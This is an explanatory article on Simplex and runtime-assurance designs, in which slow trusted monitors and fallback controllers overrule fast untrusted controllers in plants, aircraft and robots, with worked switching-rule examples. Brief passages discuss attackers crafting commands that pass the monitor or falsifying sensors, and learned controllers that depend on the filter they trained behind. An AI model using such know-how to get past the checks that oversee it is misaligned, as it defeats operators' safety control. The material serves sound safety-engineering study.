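# Slow trusted monitors over fast untrusted controllers in industry and infrastructure

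## What a split design is and what its parts do

A split design is a control system with two parts, a complex controller that runs a plant and a small trusted part that can refuse, alter or replace the controller's commands. Operators get the benefits of the complex controller, such as higher output or lower fuel use, without relying on it for safety. Chemical plants, nuclear stations and railways use versions of this design. Researchers described it for control software in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, and engineers now apply it to controllers that learn from data and to software agents built on language models.

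### The control loop

Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, whether it is a whole refinery, a single tank, a motor or a car. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) separates the plant from its environment, which is everything that disturbs the plant and that the controller cannot change, such as wind or an icy road.

A controller works in a loop. A sensor measures some physical property of the plant, such as pressure, and sends the reading to the controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and computes a command. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) carries out the command, the plant changes, and the sensor measures again. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems that one turn of such a loop can take anywhere from milliseconds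 to minutes.

On a factory floor, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and switches. A supervisory system above the PLCs collects their readings, displays them to operators and sends back new set points. For a pipeline or power grid, it may cover hundreds of remote sites, and in one of NIST's examples it polls them every 5 or 60 seconds. The control loops are therefore nested, with slow ones setting targets for fast ones, and either level can contain a complex, unverified controller.

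Many plants can injure people when a control loop goes wrong, so they also have safety systems that bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without doing harm. For a furnace, that may mean shutting off the fuel, and a car can brake to a standstill. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a circling pattern in clear air as the equivalent. Something therefore has to keep flying the aircraft after the safety system has stepped in.

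### One command on its way to the valve

In a split design, the complex controller is untrusted, and no safety claim depends on it. The trusted part is everything that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. It usually consists of a monitor, a simple fallback controller, and the switch between the untrusted controller and the fallback. The monitor reads the state of the plant and allows or blocks commands. When it overrules the untrusted controller, the fallback controller takes over. The fallback can be just a shutdown action. Some designs replace the switch with a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command to a nearby safe one.

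Suppose a vessel takes in gas through a feed valve and its pressure must never exceed 10 bar. A limit like this on the plant's physical conditions is called a safe limit. The fallback controller only shuts the valve. The monitor decides once a second, so its checking interval is one second. With the valve 60 percent open, the pressure rises by at most half a bar a second. Shutting the valve from there takes two seconds, during which the pressure rises another half bar.

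The sensor reads 8.0 bar and sends the reading to both controllers and the monitor. The untrusted controller issues a command to open the valve from 40 to 60 percent, which goes to the monitor before it can reach the valve. The monitor calculates that the pressure would be at most 8.5 bar at the next check, and would peak at no more than 9.0 bar if the fallback controller then had to shut the valve. Because that peak is below the 10 bar limit, the switch lets the command through and the valve opens.

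If the same command arrives when the sensor reads 9.2 bar, the pressure would be 9.7 bar at the next check. That is still within the limit, but shutting the valve then would be too late, because the pressure would peak at 10.2 bar. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the fallback controller shuts the valve while the pressure can still be kept within the limit. A monitor that compared only the present pressure with the limit would have accepted the command.

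Crenshaw describes the same sequence in a Simplex system and adds that both controllers compute a command at every step, so the simple controller's command is always ready. How the parts are connected matters as much as what they compute, because an untrusted program with its own line to the valve could bypass the monitor. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a design in which a module with a safety unit routes all its outside communication through that unit. This communication can include the traffic to sensors and actuators.

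A small trusted part is easier to make dependable because it has fewer states to check, so the same budget allows more thorough testing or even a proof. It also has no performance targets to meet, and, as Hobbs and colleagues note, engineers don't have to verify it again each time the untrusted controller changes.

### Sorting with a program nobody has verified

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha explains the principle with a programmer who has two programs for sorting a list. One is bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is slow but simple enough for a formal proof of correctness. The other program is fast but too complicated to verify.

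The programmer can still use the fast program safely. Each program runs in its own virtual machine, so a crash in one cannot damage the other. The fast program can reach the list only through a small verified object, which lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete any. When the program finishes, the same object goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. A timer based on the fast program's stated speed limits the wait. If the output arrives in time and passes the check, it becomes the result. Otherwise, bubble sort sorts the list.

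The scheme depends on the check being fast. For a list of 1,000 items, the check needs 999 comparisons, one for each pair of neighbours, while bubble sort may need 499,500. The time for the check grows in proportion to the length of the list (linear time), while the time for bubble sort grows with the square of the length. Without the ban on changing items, a faulty program could pass the check for order by returning the same number 1,000 times, and without the timer, a program that never finished would block the system for good.

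This system always returns a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that the proof holds even if a human does the fast sorting. The system also guarantees a limit on the wait, though a weak one. In the worst case, the user waits for the timer to run out, or for a late check to fail, and then for bubble sort. A University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, presents the example as an exam question. Joe knows bubble sort and has a 50 percent chance of getting the faster quicksort right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct and slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. If Joe hands in quicksort alone, he has an even chance of an A or an F. If he hands in both, with the check between them, he gets an A if his quicksort is correct and a B if it isn't.

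### Why control is harder than sorting

Sorting is an easy case because there is one right order, anyone can recognise it, and a wrong answer only wastes time, since bubble sort can still run on the original items. In a plant, many different valve openings may be acceptable at a given moment, and often nobody can tell whether a particular command is correct. The pressure also keeps changing during the check, and no one can take back a command once the gas is in the vessel.

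Sha's monitor judges each command by the state it would lead to. It rejects any command that might take the plant outside the region in which the simple controller can stabilise it, and accepts all others, even poor ones. The design guarantees safety but not good performance, so the untrusted controller can waste fuel, spoil a batch or run the plant badly all day without the monitor intervening.

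Safe states also need careful definition. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is within its safe limits, but no braking can save it. A state should therefore count as safe only if the fallback controller can keep the plant within its safe limits for ever from that point. These states make up the recoverable region, which is smaller than the region inside the safe limits whenever the plant has momentum or its actuators take time to act. Crenshaw applies the same requirement to the choice between controllers, saying that obeying the complex controller now must not prevent the simple one from ensuring safety later. The hard part of most real designs is computing the boundary of the recoverable region and deciding how far inside it the monitor should act.

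The monitor also gets its information about the plant only from sensors, whose readings may be wrong, whereas the checker in the sorting example reads the list itself. An early demonstration of Simplex balanced a rod upright on a moving cart, and Crenshaw concedes that the architecture could not have kept the rod from falling if a sensor had been faulty or corrupt.

### "Untrusted" and "slower"

"Untrusted" can mean that a component may be faulty, or that somebody hostile may control it. Sha's examples involve no hostility. A hospital patient may press the button of a morphine pump too often. An aircraft's guidance software, too complex to certify to the highest level, sends steering commands to an autopilot that is certified to that level. Nobody can prove that the patient or the guidance software will act safely, so the system around them has to be safe whatever they do.

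Unlike a bug, an attacker can deliberately search for commands that pass every check the monitor makes and still do damage. An attacker can also leave the commands alone and falsify the sensor readings or tamper with the monitor. NIST lists hostile governments and disgruntled employees alongside human error among the threats to industrial systems, and warns that redundancy, the usual engineering protection against breakdowns, may not be enough against a malicious attack.

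Sha and colleagues did address hostility in 1995, but only to a limited extent. They built one demonstration on a single personal computer and another on three computers that monitored one another. They claimed that the single-computer design protected against arbitrary bugs in the application software. They claimed that in the three-computer design, even an attacker with full administrator rights on one computer could not degrade the control, because the other two would vote to remove that computer from command. This added protection came from the separate hardware and covered the capture of only one machine. A safety argument for a faulty controller therefore does not apply to a hostile one until someone has shown that the controller cannot reach the trusted part.

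"Slower" has three meanings. The trusted part may run on a slower processor, such as an older chip that engineers understand well, and take longer to compute each decision. It may check less often: if the untrusted controller issues a command every 10 milliseconds and the monitor decides every 100, nine commands in ten take effect without being checked individually. Or the fallback controller may run the plant more cautiously, at a lower speed, pressure or output. Crenshaw describes a demonstration for the US Navy, a capsule that dived and surfaced like a submarine, and says its simple controller is "robust but has lousy performance".

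Caution of that kind reduces production but does not affect safety. Delay is more serious, whether it comes from the processor or the interval between decisions, because the plant keeps moving until the next decision takes effect. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues therefore require the monitor to switch controllers if the plant could leave its safe region within the next update period. In the three-computer system of 1995, the group replaced a misbehaving leader within two sampling periods of the violation becoming detectable. The period used was the longest of any computer in the group, so the slowest computer determined the delay for all of them.

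A trusted part can include both fast and slow components. In the sorting example, the check takes far less time than either sorting program, and only the fallback is slow.

### Where the idea came from

The sorting scheme is a form of recovery block, a software technique developed in the 1970s. A recovery block runs one version of a program and tests the output. If the output fails, it restores the data it started from and runs another version. A physical plant such as a chemical reactor can't be restored to its state of a minute ago, so the Simplex architecture keeps the test and the second version but continues from the plant's current state. The fallback controller therefore needs that state to be recoverable.

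Sha and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, were addressing manufacturers' fear of changing their factory software. They describe a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality with a small change to the control logic. The line manager refused to install it because the PLCs ran several hundred lines of code whose author had left the company, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

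The standard protection of the time, several computers voting on each output, did not help. Identical copies of a program share its design errors, and voting also produced what the 1995 report calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer in three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect; if they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Under Simplex, the new software first ran alongside the old, and the system monitored its output without using it. Once that output had settled, the new software took over and stayed in control as long as it kept the plant in a safe condition. When the developers demonstrated the balancing rod, a tabletop device, they invited audience members to insert bugs into the control program while it ran, and they reported that the control could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line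 control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to an industrial process, thin-film deposition in semiconductor manufacturing.

The best-known statement of the idea is Sha (2001), *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It questions the common belief that diversity makes software robust because teams writing separate versions will avoid one another's mistakes. The University of Illinois lecture summarizes the argument: each extra version takes effort away from the others because budgets are finite, and the loss is large under a simple formula linking reliability to effort and complexity. Sha would rather spend the effort on one simple component that covers the critical requirements. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example already in service. Its elaborate flight control software is backed up by a second controller based on control laws from the 747 with more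 than 25 years of use.

Later authors often use the term "runtime assurance". Phan and colleagues call the parts an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module, while Hobbs and colleagues call them a primary controller, a backup controller and a monitor. The term is broader and also covers safety filters and systems in which the untrusted controller is a person. Hobbs and colleagues open with such a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system calculated that a crash was close, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

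## How the monitor decides when to take over

To protect the plant, the monitor has to take over before the plant leaves the recoverable region. But if it switches earlier than necessary, the system uses the untrusted controller less than it safely could. Much of the later research on Simplex therefore concerns where to set the switching boundary.

### Within limits but beyond rescue

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, the distance of some quantity from its set point. The plant is unstable: the further x has drifted, the faster it drifts, roughly as a chemical reaction speeds up when it heats. A controller can push with a command u of at most 1 in either direction. If x′ stands for the change in x per second, the plant obeys

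x′ = x + u, with |u| ≤ 1,

and its safe limits are |x| ≤ 2.

At x = 0.5, a full push back (u = −1) outweighs the drift, and x falls. At x = 1, the push and the drift cancel, so a controller can hold the plant there but can't bring it back. At x = 1.2, even under a full push, x keeps growing, slowly at first and then faster, and passes 2 about 1.6 seconds later, so no controller can keep it within the safe limits. The recoverable region therefore runs only from −1 to 1, half the width of the safe limits.

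The recoverable region depends on the fallback controller as well as the plant. A fallback that never used more than half the available push could recover only from states between −0.5 and 0.5. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, gives the region for a rover whose fallback controller only brakes. It consists of the states in which the stopping distance, v²/(2a), is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle, where v is the speed and a the maximum deceleration. At 4 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the rover needs more than 4 metres of clear ground.

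Engineers can derive the switching rule once they know the recoverable region. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for a monitor that decides at fixed intervals. The monitor must switch if the proposed command could take the plant to an unsafe state before the next decision, or could leave it outside the recoverable region at that decision. Under this rule, a plant that starts in a recoverable state stays safe forever.

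Suppose the monitor of the example plant decides every 0.1 seconds and the untrusted controller proposes u = +1, a full push outwards. After 0.1 seconds x will be 1.105(x + 1) − 1, which is more than 1 if x started above 0.81, so the monitor must block this command above 0.81. It can allow u = 0 up to about 0.90, and u = −1 up to 1. Because this threshold depends on the command, a monitor that checks only the state has to assume the worst command and switch earlier than necessary.

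This calculation is easy because the plant has one variable and an exact solution, but a real plant may have dozens of variables and no exact solution. According to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), computing the largest recoverable region is often inefficient when there are many variables and the dynamics are nonlinear. Engineers settle for a smaller region that they can prove to be recoverable, which leaves out some states from which the plant could also recover.

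### Lyapunov ellipsoids

The oldest of the methods in common use relies on a Lyapunov function, a number V that behaves like energy. It is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the fallback controller is in command. For a linear plant, engineers usually choose V = xᵀPx, where x is now the list of state variables and P is a matrix that weights them. The states with

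xᵀPx ≤ c

form an ellipsoid. Because V only falls, the fallback controller can never carry the plant out of it, and if the whole ellipsoid lies within the safe limits, every state in it is recoverable. The monitor needs only a few multiplications to test the inequality.

If the plant and its limits are both linear, standard optimisation software can find P and the fallback controller together by solving a linear matrix inequality. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the ellipsoid's surface marks the last recoverable states and the monitor switches at a threshold a set margin inside it.

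The test takes little computation but is conservative. Suppose the example plant's fallback is u = −2x, which turns the plant's equation into x′ = −x. The function V = x² then falls steadily to zero, but the command −2x stays within the limit of 1 only while |x| is at most 0.5. A purely linear calculation therefore certifies the region from −0.5 to 0.5, which is half of the recoverable region. A gentler fallback, u = −1.25x, extends the certified region to 0.8 but returns the plant to its set point four times more slowly.

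The loss can be worse with several variables. An ellipsoid is symmetric and convex, but the true region of a nonlinear plant may be neither, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*.

### Barrier certificates

Barrier-based Simplex, the design of Damare and colleagues, replaces V with a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the state that is negative at every unsafe state and can't fall below zero while the fallback controller is in command. The condition that ensures this is

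h′ + σ(h) ≥ 0,

where h′ is the rate of change of h under the fallback controller and σ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. While h is large it may fall quickly, but at h = 0 its rate of change can't be negative, so the plant never crosses the barrier.

For the example plant, h = 1 − x² serves as a barrier if the fallback pushes with −2x up to the limit of 1 and with full force beyond that. At x = 1 the push just balances the drift, so h does not fall. This certificate covers the whole recoverable region because it accounts for the limit on the push, whereas the linear calculation went only as far as the states where the push reaches that limit. Damare and colleagues use two automated methods to find certificates. The first starts from a Lyapunov ellipsoid and expands it into less regular shapes, but it works only if polynomials describe the plant's dynamics. The second trains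 a neural network as a candidate for h and then checks it with optimisation software.

While the plant runs, the monitor estimates the value of h one interval ahead from its present value and rate of change under the proposed command. It subtracts λ, the largest error the estimate could have anywhere in the plant's operating range, and switches if

ĥ − λ ≤ 0,

where ĥ is the estimate. It also switches if the plant is close enough to the edge of the operating range to leave it within the interval, since λ would then no longer hold.

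At x = 0.8 with u = +1, the example plant has h = 0.36, falling at 2.88 a second. The estimate for 0.1 seconds ahead is 0.072, which is below the λ of 0.15, so the monitor switches. It didn't need to, because h would have been 0.02 and the plant still recoverable. With a little more arithmetic, the monitor can give the untrusted controller more room by also accounting for how fast the rate itself is changing. The estimate then drops to 0.025, but λ shrinks to 0.011, so the command passes.

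Damare and colleagues applied the design to a simulated microgrid, a local electricity network that can run on its own. The untrusted controller was a neural network that had learned by trial and error to regulate the voltage of a solar inverter. The fallback was a droop controller, a simple, long-established design that adjusts voltage in proportion to the load. A journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, reports that the monitor switched to the fallback, on average, only a few control periods before an unsafe controller would have broken a limit. The plant also stayed safe when the researchers attacked the neural network but not the sensors or the monitor, even though the monitor had only an approximate model of the plant with a known error bound.

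### Reachability while the plant runs

Reachability analysis computes every state the plant could enter from its present one, allowing for sensor errors and disturbances, and so lets the monitor apply the switching rule directly. If Reach(t) is the set of states possible after t seconds, η the checking interval and R the recoverable region, the monitor accepts a command only if

Reach(η) ⊆ R,

and no set before then contains an unsafe state. Suppose the sensor of the example plant is accurate to 0.05 and reads 0.80. The true x lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and after 0.1 seconds of u = +1 it will lie between 0.93 and 1.04. Part of that range is unrecoverable, so the monitor switches. With a reading of 0.75, the range would end at 0.99 and the command would pass.

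The methods combine well. The earlier paper *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* finds R with a barrier certificate, then uses reachability to look one interval ahead. Its test cases were a water tank pump and a car controller that obeys stop signs.

Reachability can also enlarge R. Suppose engineers have certified only the ellipsoid from −0.5 to 0.5 and the plant is at 0.7. The monitor can compute that the fallback would bring x down to 0.5 in about half a second without approaching a limit, so 0.7 is recoverable too. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) similarly combines offline analysis with online computation. For a balancing rod driven by a motor of limited force, its method verified a region more than twice as large as the earlier approach did. The computation ran on small embedded processors, which no one had shown before for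 a plant that mixes continuous motion with switching.

The method makes the monitor switch too early, because errors accumulate in the set of possible states it computes. A computer has to represent that set with a simple shape, such as a box, and each new box it draws around a curved set includes states the plant can't reach. The computation also has to finish on time. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* adjusts the precision to the time left before the deadline, but the shortest time it could guarantee on an Infineon microcontroller was about 33 milliseconds. That would be fast enough for a controller that issues a command every 100 milliseconds, but too slow for one that issues a command every 10.

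A more recent proposal, *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), moves most of the work offline. Engineers certify a recovery manoeuvre for a robot in advance, and the online part only calculates how long the robot can wait before it must start the manoeuvre. They need an accurate model of the robot during the recovery, but no model of its behaviour under the untrusted controller.

### Black-Box Simplex: a stored way out

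All of these methods require a fallback controller that somebody has analysed in advance. Such controllers can be hard to build, and some of the best candidates, such as neural networks and controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, are also the hardest to verify. Mehmood and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement in their Black-Box Simplex, where only the monitor has to be correct.

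At each step the untrusted controller proposes one command. The fallback controller adds backup commands that should bring the plant to a state where it can safely remain, such as a car parked at the roadside. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the plant would stay safe during the sequence and indefinitely afterwards, the monitor stores the sequence and sends its first command to the plant. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and sends the next command from the last stored sequence. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) had already used a stored recovery sequence, but that sequence ended by handing the plant to a designated backup controller.

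The system starts with a safe sequence stored, and the monitor replaces the stored sequence only with one it has found safe, which proves that there is always a safe sequence to follow. A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this proof, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem. It proves that the untrusted controller's commands always take effect if every proposed command leaves the plant recoverable, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

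In one of two simulated tests of the design, robots spaced around a circle had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of one another. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times and used the stored one. All 12 robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. For seven robots, checking a sequence took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop when the sensors were inexact and about 2 milliseconds when disturbances acted at every step. The robots chose a new command every 300 milliseconds, so the check used less than 1 percent of the time available.

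The other simulation sent F-16 fighters towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which was designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two fighters passed 175 feet apart, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the fighters at least 5,342 feet apart, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart and changed their routes much less. Fifteen aircraft fell into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, and came no closer than 1,500.5 feet.

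The timing is tighter for the aircraft. The simulator ran 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft, so simulating 15 aircraft one after another would be less than four times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate about seven seconds of flight, but the fighters take almost two minutes to cross the circle. An onboard version would need faster code or many processors running in parallel.

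A fixed list of commands also has a weakness on unstable plants. On the example plant, a list could bring x to zero and then hold u = 0 for ever, but any disturbance would start a drift that the list would not correct. The sequence would have to end with a simple feedback controller that engineers have verified for a small region around zero. Mehmood and colleagues suggest this, but it requires a little of the offline proof that the design was meant to avoid.

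### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller kept control permanently once it took over. Phan and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a way to correct the untrusted controller, which might well repeat its mistake until someone repaired it. But a system that never hands back control loses the untrusted controller's performance after one bad command, even if the cause was a passing disturbance.

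Returning control immediately can cause repeated switching between the two controllers. Suppose the monitor of the example plant gave control back as soon as x fell below 0.81, while the untrusted controller was still pushing outwards. Within a tenth of a second x would reach about 0.99. The fallback would need about three seconds to bring it down again, and the cycle would repeat. Engineers prevent rapid switching with hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for each direction. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the example plant returned control only at x = 0.5, an untrusted controller that had recovered would have room to steer back towards zero, but the monitor would take over again after two intervals if the controller was still pushing outwards.

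Barrier-based Simplex sets the return threshold by time. The monitor hands back control if

h ≥ mη|h′|,

which means that h, at its present rate of change, would take at least m intervals to reach zero. The plant must also be far enough from the edge of its operating range to stay inside for m intervals. Damare and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb, since an ill-judged return costs performance and the ordinary switching test still guards the plant. Phan and colleagues make the link explicit by requiring that the return condition can never hold in a state where the monitor would reject the untrusted controller's next command.

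Neural Simplex has two rules for returning control to the untrusted controller. The monitor can simulate that controller for a number of steps and hand back control if the monitor would not have to step in again during that time, or it can wait until the plant is a fixed distance from the switching boundary. The design also tries to correct the fault in the untrusted controller, which is a neural network. While the fallback runs the plant, the network continues to propose commands, but these are not sent to the actuators. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and a training program penalises those that would have left the plant in an unrecoverable state.

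The penalties made a large difference. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a rod, each for a million time steps. For some networks, a filter replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one, and the network learned only from the replacement. Others received a penalty for their own unrecoverable commands. In 1,000 test runs, the networks trained behind the filter produced an unrecoverable command every time, typically after about 15 steps, while the penalised networks never did in runs of 500 steps. A controller that has always trained behind a monitor may therefore depend on it, because it never learns which commands the monitor was blocking.

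Dynamic Simplex, by Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), uses a fast method to decide when to switch to the fallback and a slower one to decide when to switch back. The first decision is urgent, but the plant is already safe when the monitor considers the return, so there is time for a more thorough calculation. In tests on a simulated self-driving car, a neural network made the urgent decision by estimating each controller's speed and risk of collision. For the return, a planner used tree search to explore many possible futures with changing weather, traffic and sensor failures. The planner penalized frequent switching only when considering a return, so the penalty could not discourage a switch to the fallback. The car had fewer collisions and performed better than with rival switching methods.

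Its urgent decision, however, weighs estimated speed against estimated risk and does not prove safety. The car stays with the faster controller if that option scores higher overall. Luo and colleagues say a real application should add a verified switching condition, which would have to come from one of the methods described above.

### Several fallback controllers

A plant can have more than one fallback. A slow, cautious controller may recover from states that a faster one can't handle, but it takes longer to finish the job. Jäger and colleagues let the monitor choose among several fallbacks while the plant runs, and tested this on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. In *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) automatically generate the switching rule and extensions of the fallback controller.

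For each fallback, the possible states were divided into small cells, and reachability was used offline to find the cells from which the robot would recover. This was done separately for different path curvatures and took about 100 minutes per fallback. As the robot moves, the monitor checks the curvature ahead and uses only the cells that are safe for that stretch. It accepts a command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. If none could, the last fallback that qualified takes over, and the monitor may switch to a faster one as soon as the robot enters that fallback's region. Control returns to the untrusted controller when V(x) ≤ αc, where α < 1 shrinks the ellipsoid to provide hysteresis.

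The researchers tested the slow fallback alone, the fast one alone, and both together, with 1,000 simulated runs for each. They reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 1 metre from its path. With the slow fallback alone, the monitor stepped in at an average of 0.41 metres from the path and recovery took 2.8 seconds. With the fast one alone, the figures were 0.39 metres and 2.3 seconds, and with both they were 0.44 metres and 2.5 seconds. Using both gave the untrusted controller slightly more room, and recovery took only 0.2 seconds longer than with the fast fallback alone.

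These runs used the same equations as the offline analysis. On the physical robot, with its slipping wheels and delayed motors, a monitor that looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead let the robot stray by as much as 11 metres. Looking ten steps ahead kept it within the 1-metre limit with either fallback alone, but with both combined it still broke the limit three times, by up to 11 centimetres. Every arrangement stayed within the limit only at 15 steps, where the largest deviation was 0.68 metres. Three later runs used 12 steps and a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the monitor stepped in about once per run, for around a second.

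The recoverable region was therefore provably correct only for a robot simpler than the real one, and the researchers found the necessary margin by trial. Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, out of the 50 available. In simulation, varying the hysteresis parameter α between 0.8 and 1 had no consistent effect, probably because the certified region was much larger than the ellipsoid at which control returned.

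### Giving an adapting controller time to recover

Some untrusted controllers must act wrongly before they can detect a fault and correct for it. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) simulated a spacecraft whose learned controller infers actuator faults from the way the craft responds. If a fault reverses an actuator, the first commands turn the craft the wrong way, and the controller needs that error to detect the reversal. It recovered from 97.8 percent of reversals within the range of faults it had trained on, while a conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none.

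Shojaei found that a monitor that locked the craft into a safe holding mode could suppress even this capable controller. The remedy was to set a deadline for recovery. The monitor lets the controller continue through a brief excursion and takes over if it has not recovered in time. A statistical method called split conformal prediction sets the deadline. It uses a separate batch of trial runs to find a threshold that new cases of the same kind will fall within with a chosen probability. With this rule, the controller remained 94.5 percent autonomous, and the monitor still caught failures to recover.

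The guarantee holds only for faults that resemble those in the trial runs. A retrained version of the controller recovered from only 57 to 67 percent of faults outside its training range. The plant must also stay inside the recoverable region. A monitor could let the example plant briefly exceed 0.81 if there were evidence that the controller was about to bring it back, but at 1.2 waiting would only move the plant closer to its limit.

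## Altering commands instead of switching controllers

When a monitor switches controllers, the plant loses all the benefit of the untrusted controller, even if only one command was slightly too strong. A safety filter keeps the untrusted controller running and changes only its unsafe commands, by as little as possible. Most plants already contain simple filters of this kind.

### Limits and interlocks

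The simplest filter is an absolute limit, which engineers call clamping. If a valve may open to 60 percent at most, the PLC reduces any larger command to 60 percent. Clamping a command u to the range −1 to 1 gives max(−1, min(1, u)). A rate limit restricts how fast a command may change. At 5 percentage points a second, a valve takes at least four seconds to go from 40 to 60 percent. An interlock makes one action depend on the state of something else. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, which can't move while its doors are open or open them while it is moving.

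These devices are cheap and easy to test, and they catch gross errors such as a misplaced decimal point. But absolute limits and rate limits ignore the state of the plant. In the earlier example of an unstable plant, x′ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, no controller can bring x back once it passes 1. If engineers restrict the untrusted controller to a tenth of the available push, so that |u| ≤ 0.1, a command of u = 0.1 held for a tenth of a second moves x from 0 to about 0.01, which is easy to correct. But if the controller keeps repeating that command, x passes 1 after 2.4 seconds. A fixed limit that allows the first command also allows all the later ones, because they are identical.

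A rate limit can make a plant less safe. If the example plant's actuator can change its push by only 1 unit a second, reversing from +1 to −1 takes two seconds, and x keeps rising during that time. To stop at 1, the controller would have to start reversing before x reached −0.14, which is on the other side of the set point. A rate limit that protects an actuator therefore shrinks the recoverable region, so the monitor's calculations have to include the limit.

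Nested control loops cause a further problem. Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, describe a quadrotor drone whose outer loop controls position by sending tilt commands to an inner loop. The outer loop has no information about the inner loop's safety limits, and a large position error can make it command tilts that destabilise the inner loop. Clamping the outer loop's commands doesn't prevent this, so they put a filter on the inner loop.

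Interlocks take account of the state, but usually only of on-off conditions, such as whether a door is open. They can also restrict the safety system itself. For instance, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling.

According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), process plants run by learning controllers typically need to stay within their limits at every moment, during training as well as in operation. Standard methods for learning under constraints mostly satisfy the limits only on average, and only after training has finished.

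### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function filter has a limit that moves with the state of the plant. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. It uses a function h of the state that is positive inside a recoverable region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A barrier certificate, described in the last section, shows that one particular fallback controller keeps h from falling below zero. A control barrier function needs no particular controller. It only requires that, at every state in the region, some command within the actuator's range satisfies

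h′ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition has the same form as the one for a barrier certificate: the smaller the margin, the more slowly h may fall, until at the edge it may not fall at all. Hobbs and colleagues explain why the condition has to apply throughout the region: the edge has no thickness, so a rule that applied only there would be of little practical use.

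At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_des)², subject to h′ ≥ −αh and |u| ≤ 1,

where u_des is the command that the untrusted controller proposes. If u_des already meets the conditions, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the nearest command that does meet them. When the plant's rate of change depends linearly on the command, this is a quadratic program, a standard problem that software can solve quickly.

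For the example plant, h = 1 − x guards the upper edge of the recoverable region, and 1 + x guards the lower edge in the same way. Since h′ = −(x + u), the condition becomes

u ≤ α(1 − x) − x.

At x = 0.9 with α = 1, the right-hand side is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the untrusted controller proposes u = 1, the filter sends −0.8 instead. A proposal of −0.9 would pass unchanged, and at x = 0.2 the filter would allow anything up to 0.6. With a single command, the filter is a clamp whose limit depends on the state. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the filter also reduces to clamping for certain linear plants, given a suitable measure of the distance between commands.

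The filter never requires a stronger push than the actuator can deliver. When x is at most 1, α(1 − x) can't be negative, so the limit on u is at least −x, which is at least −1. At x = 1 the limit is exactly −1, the full push that holds the plant in place.

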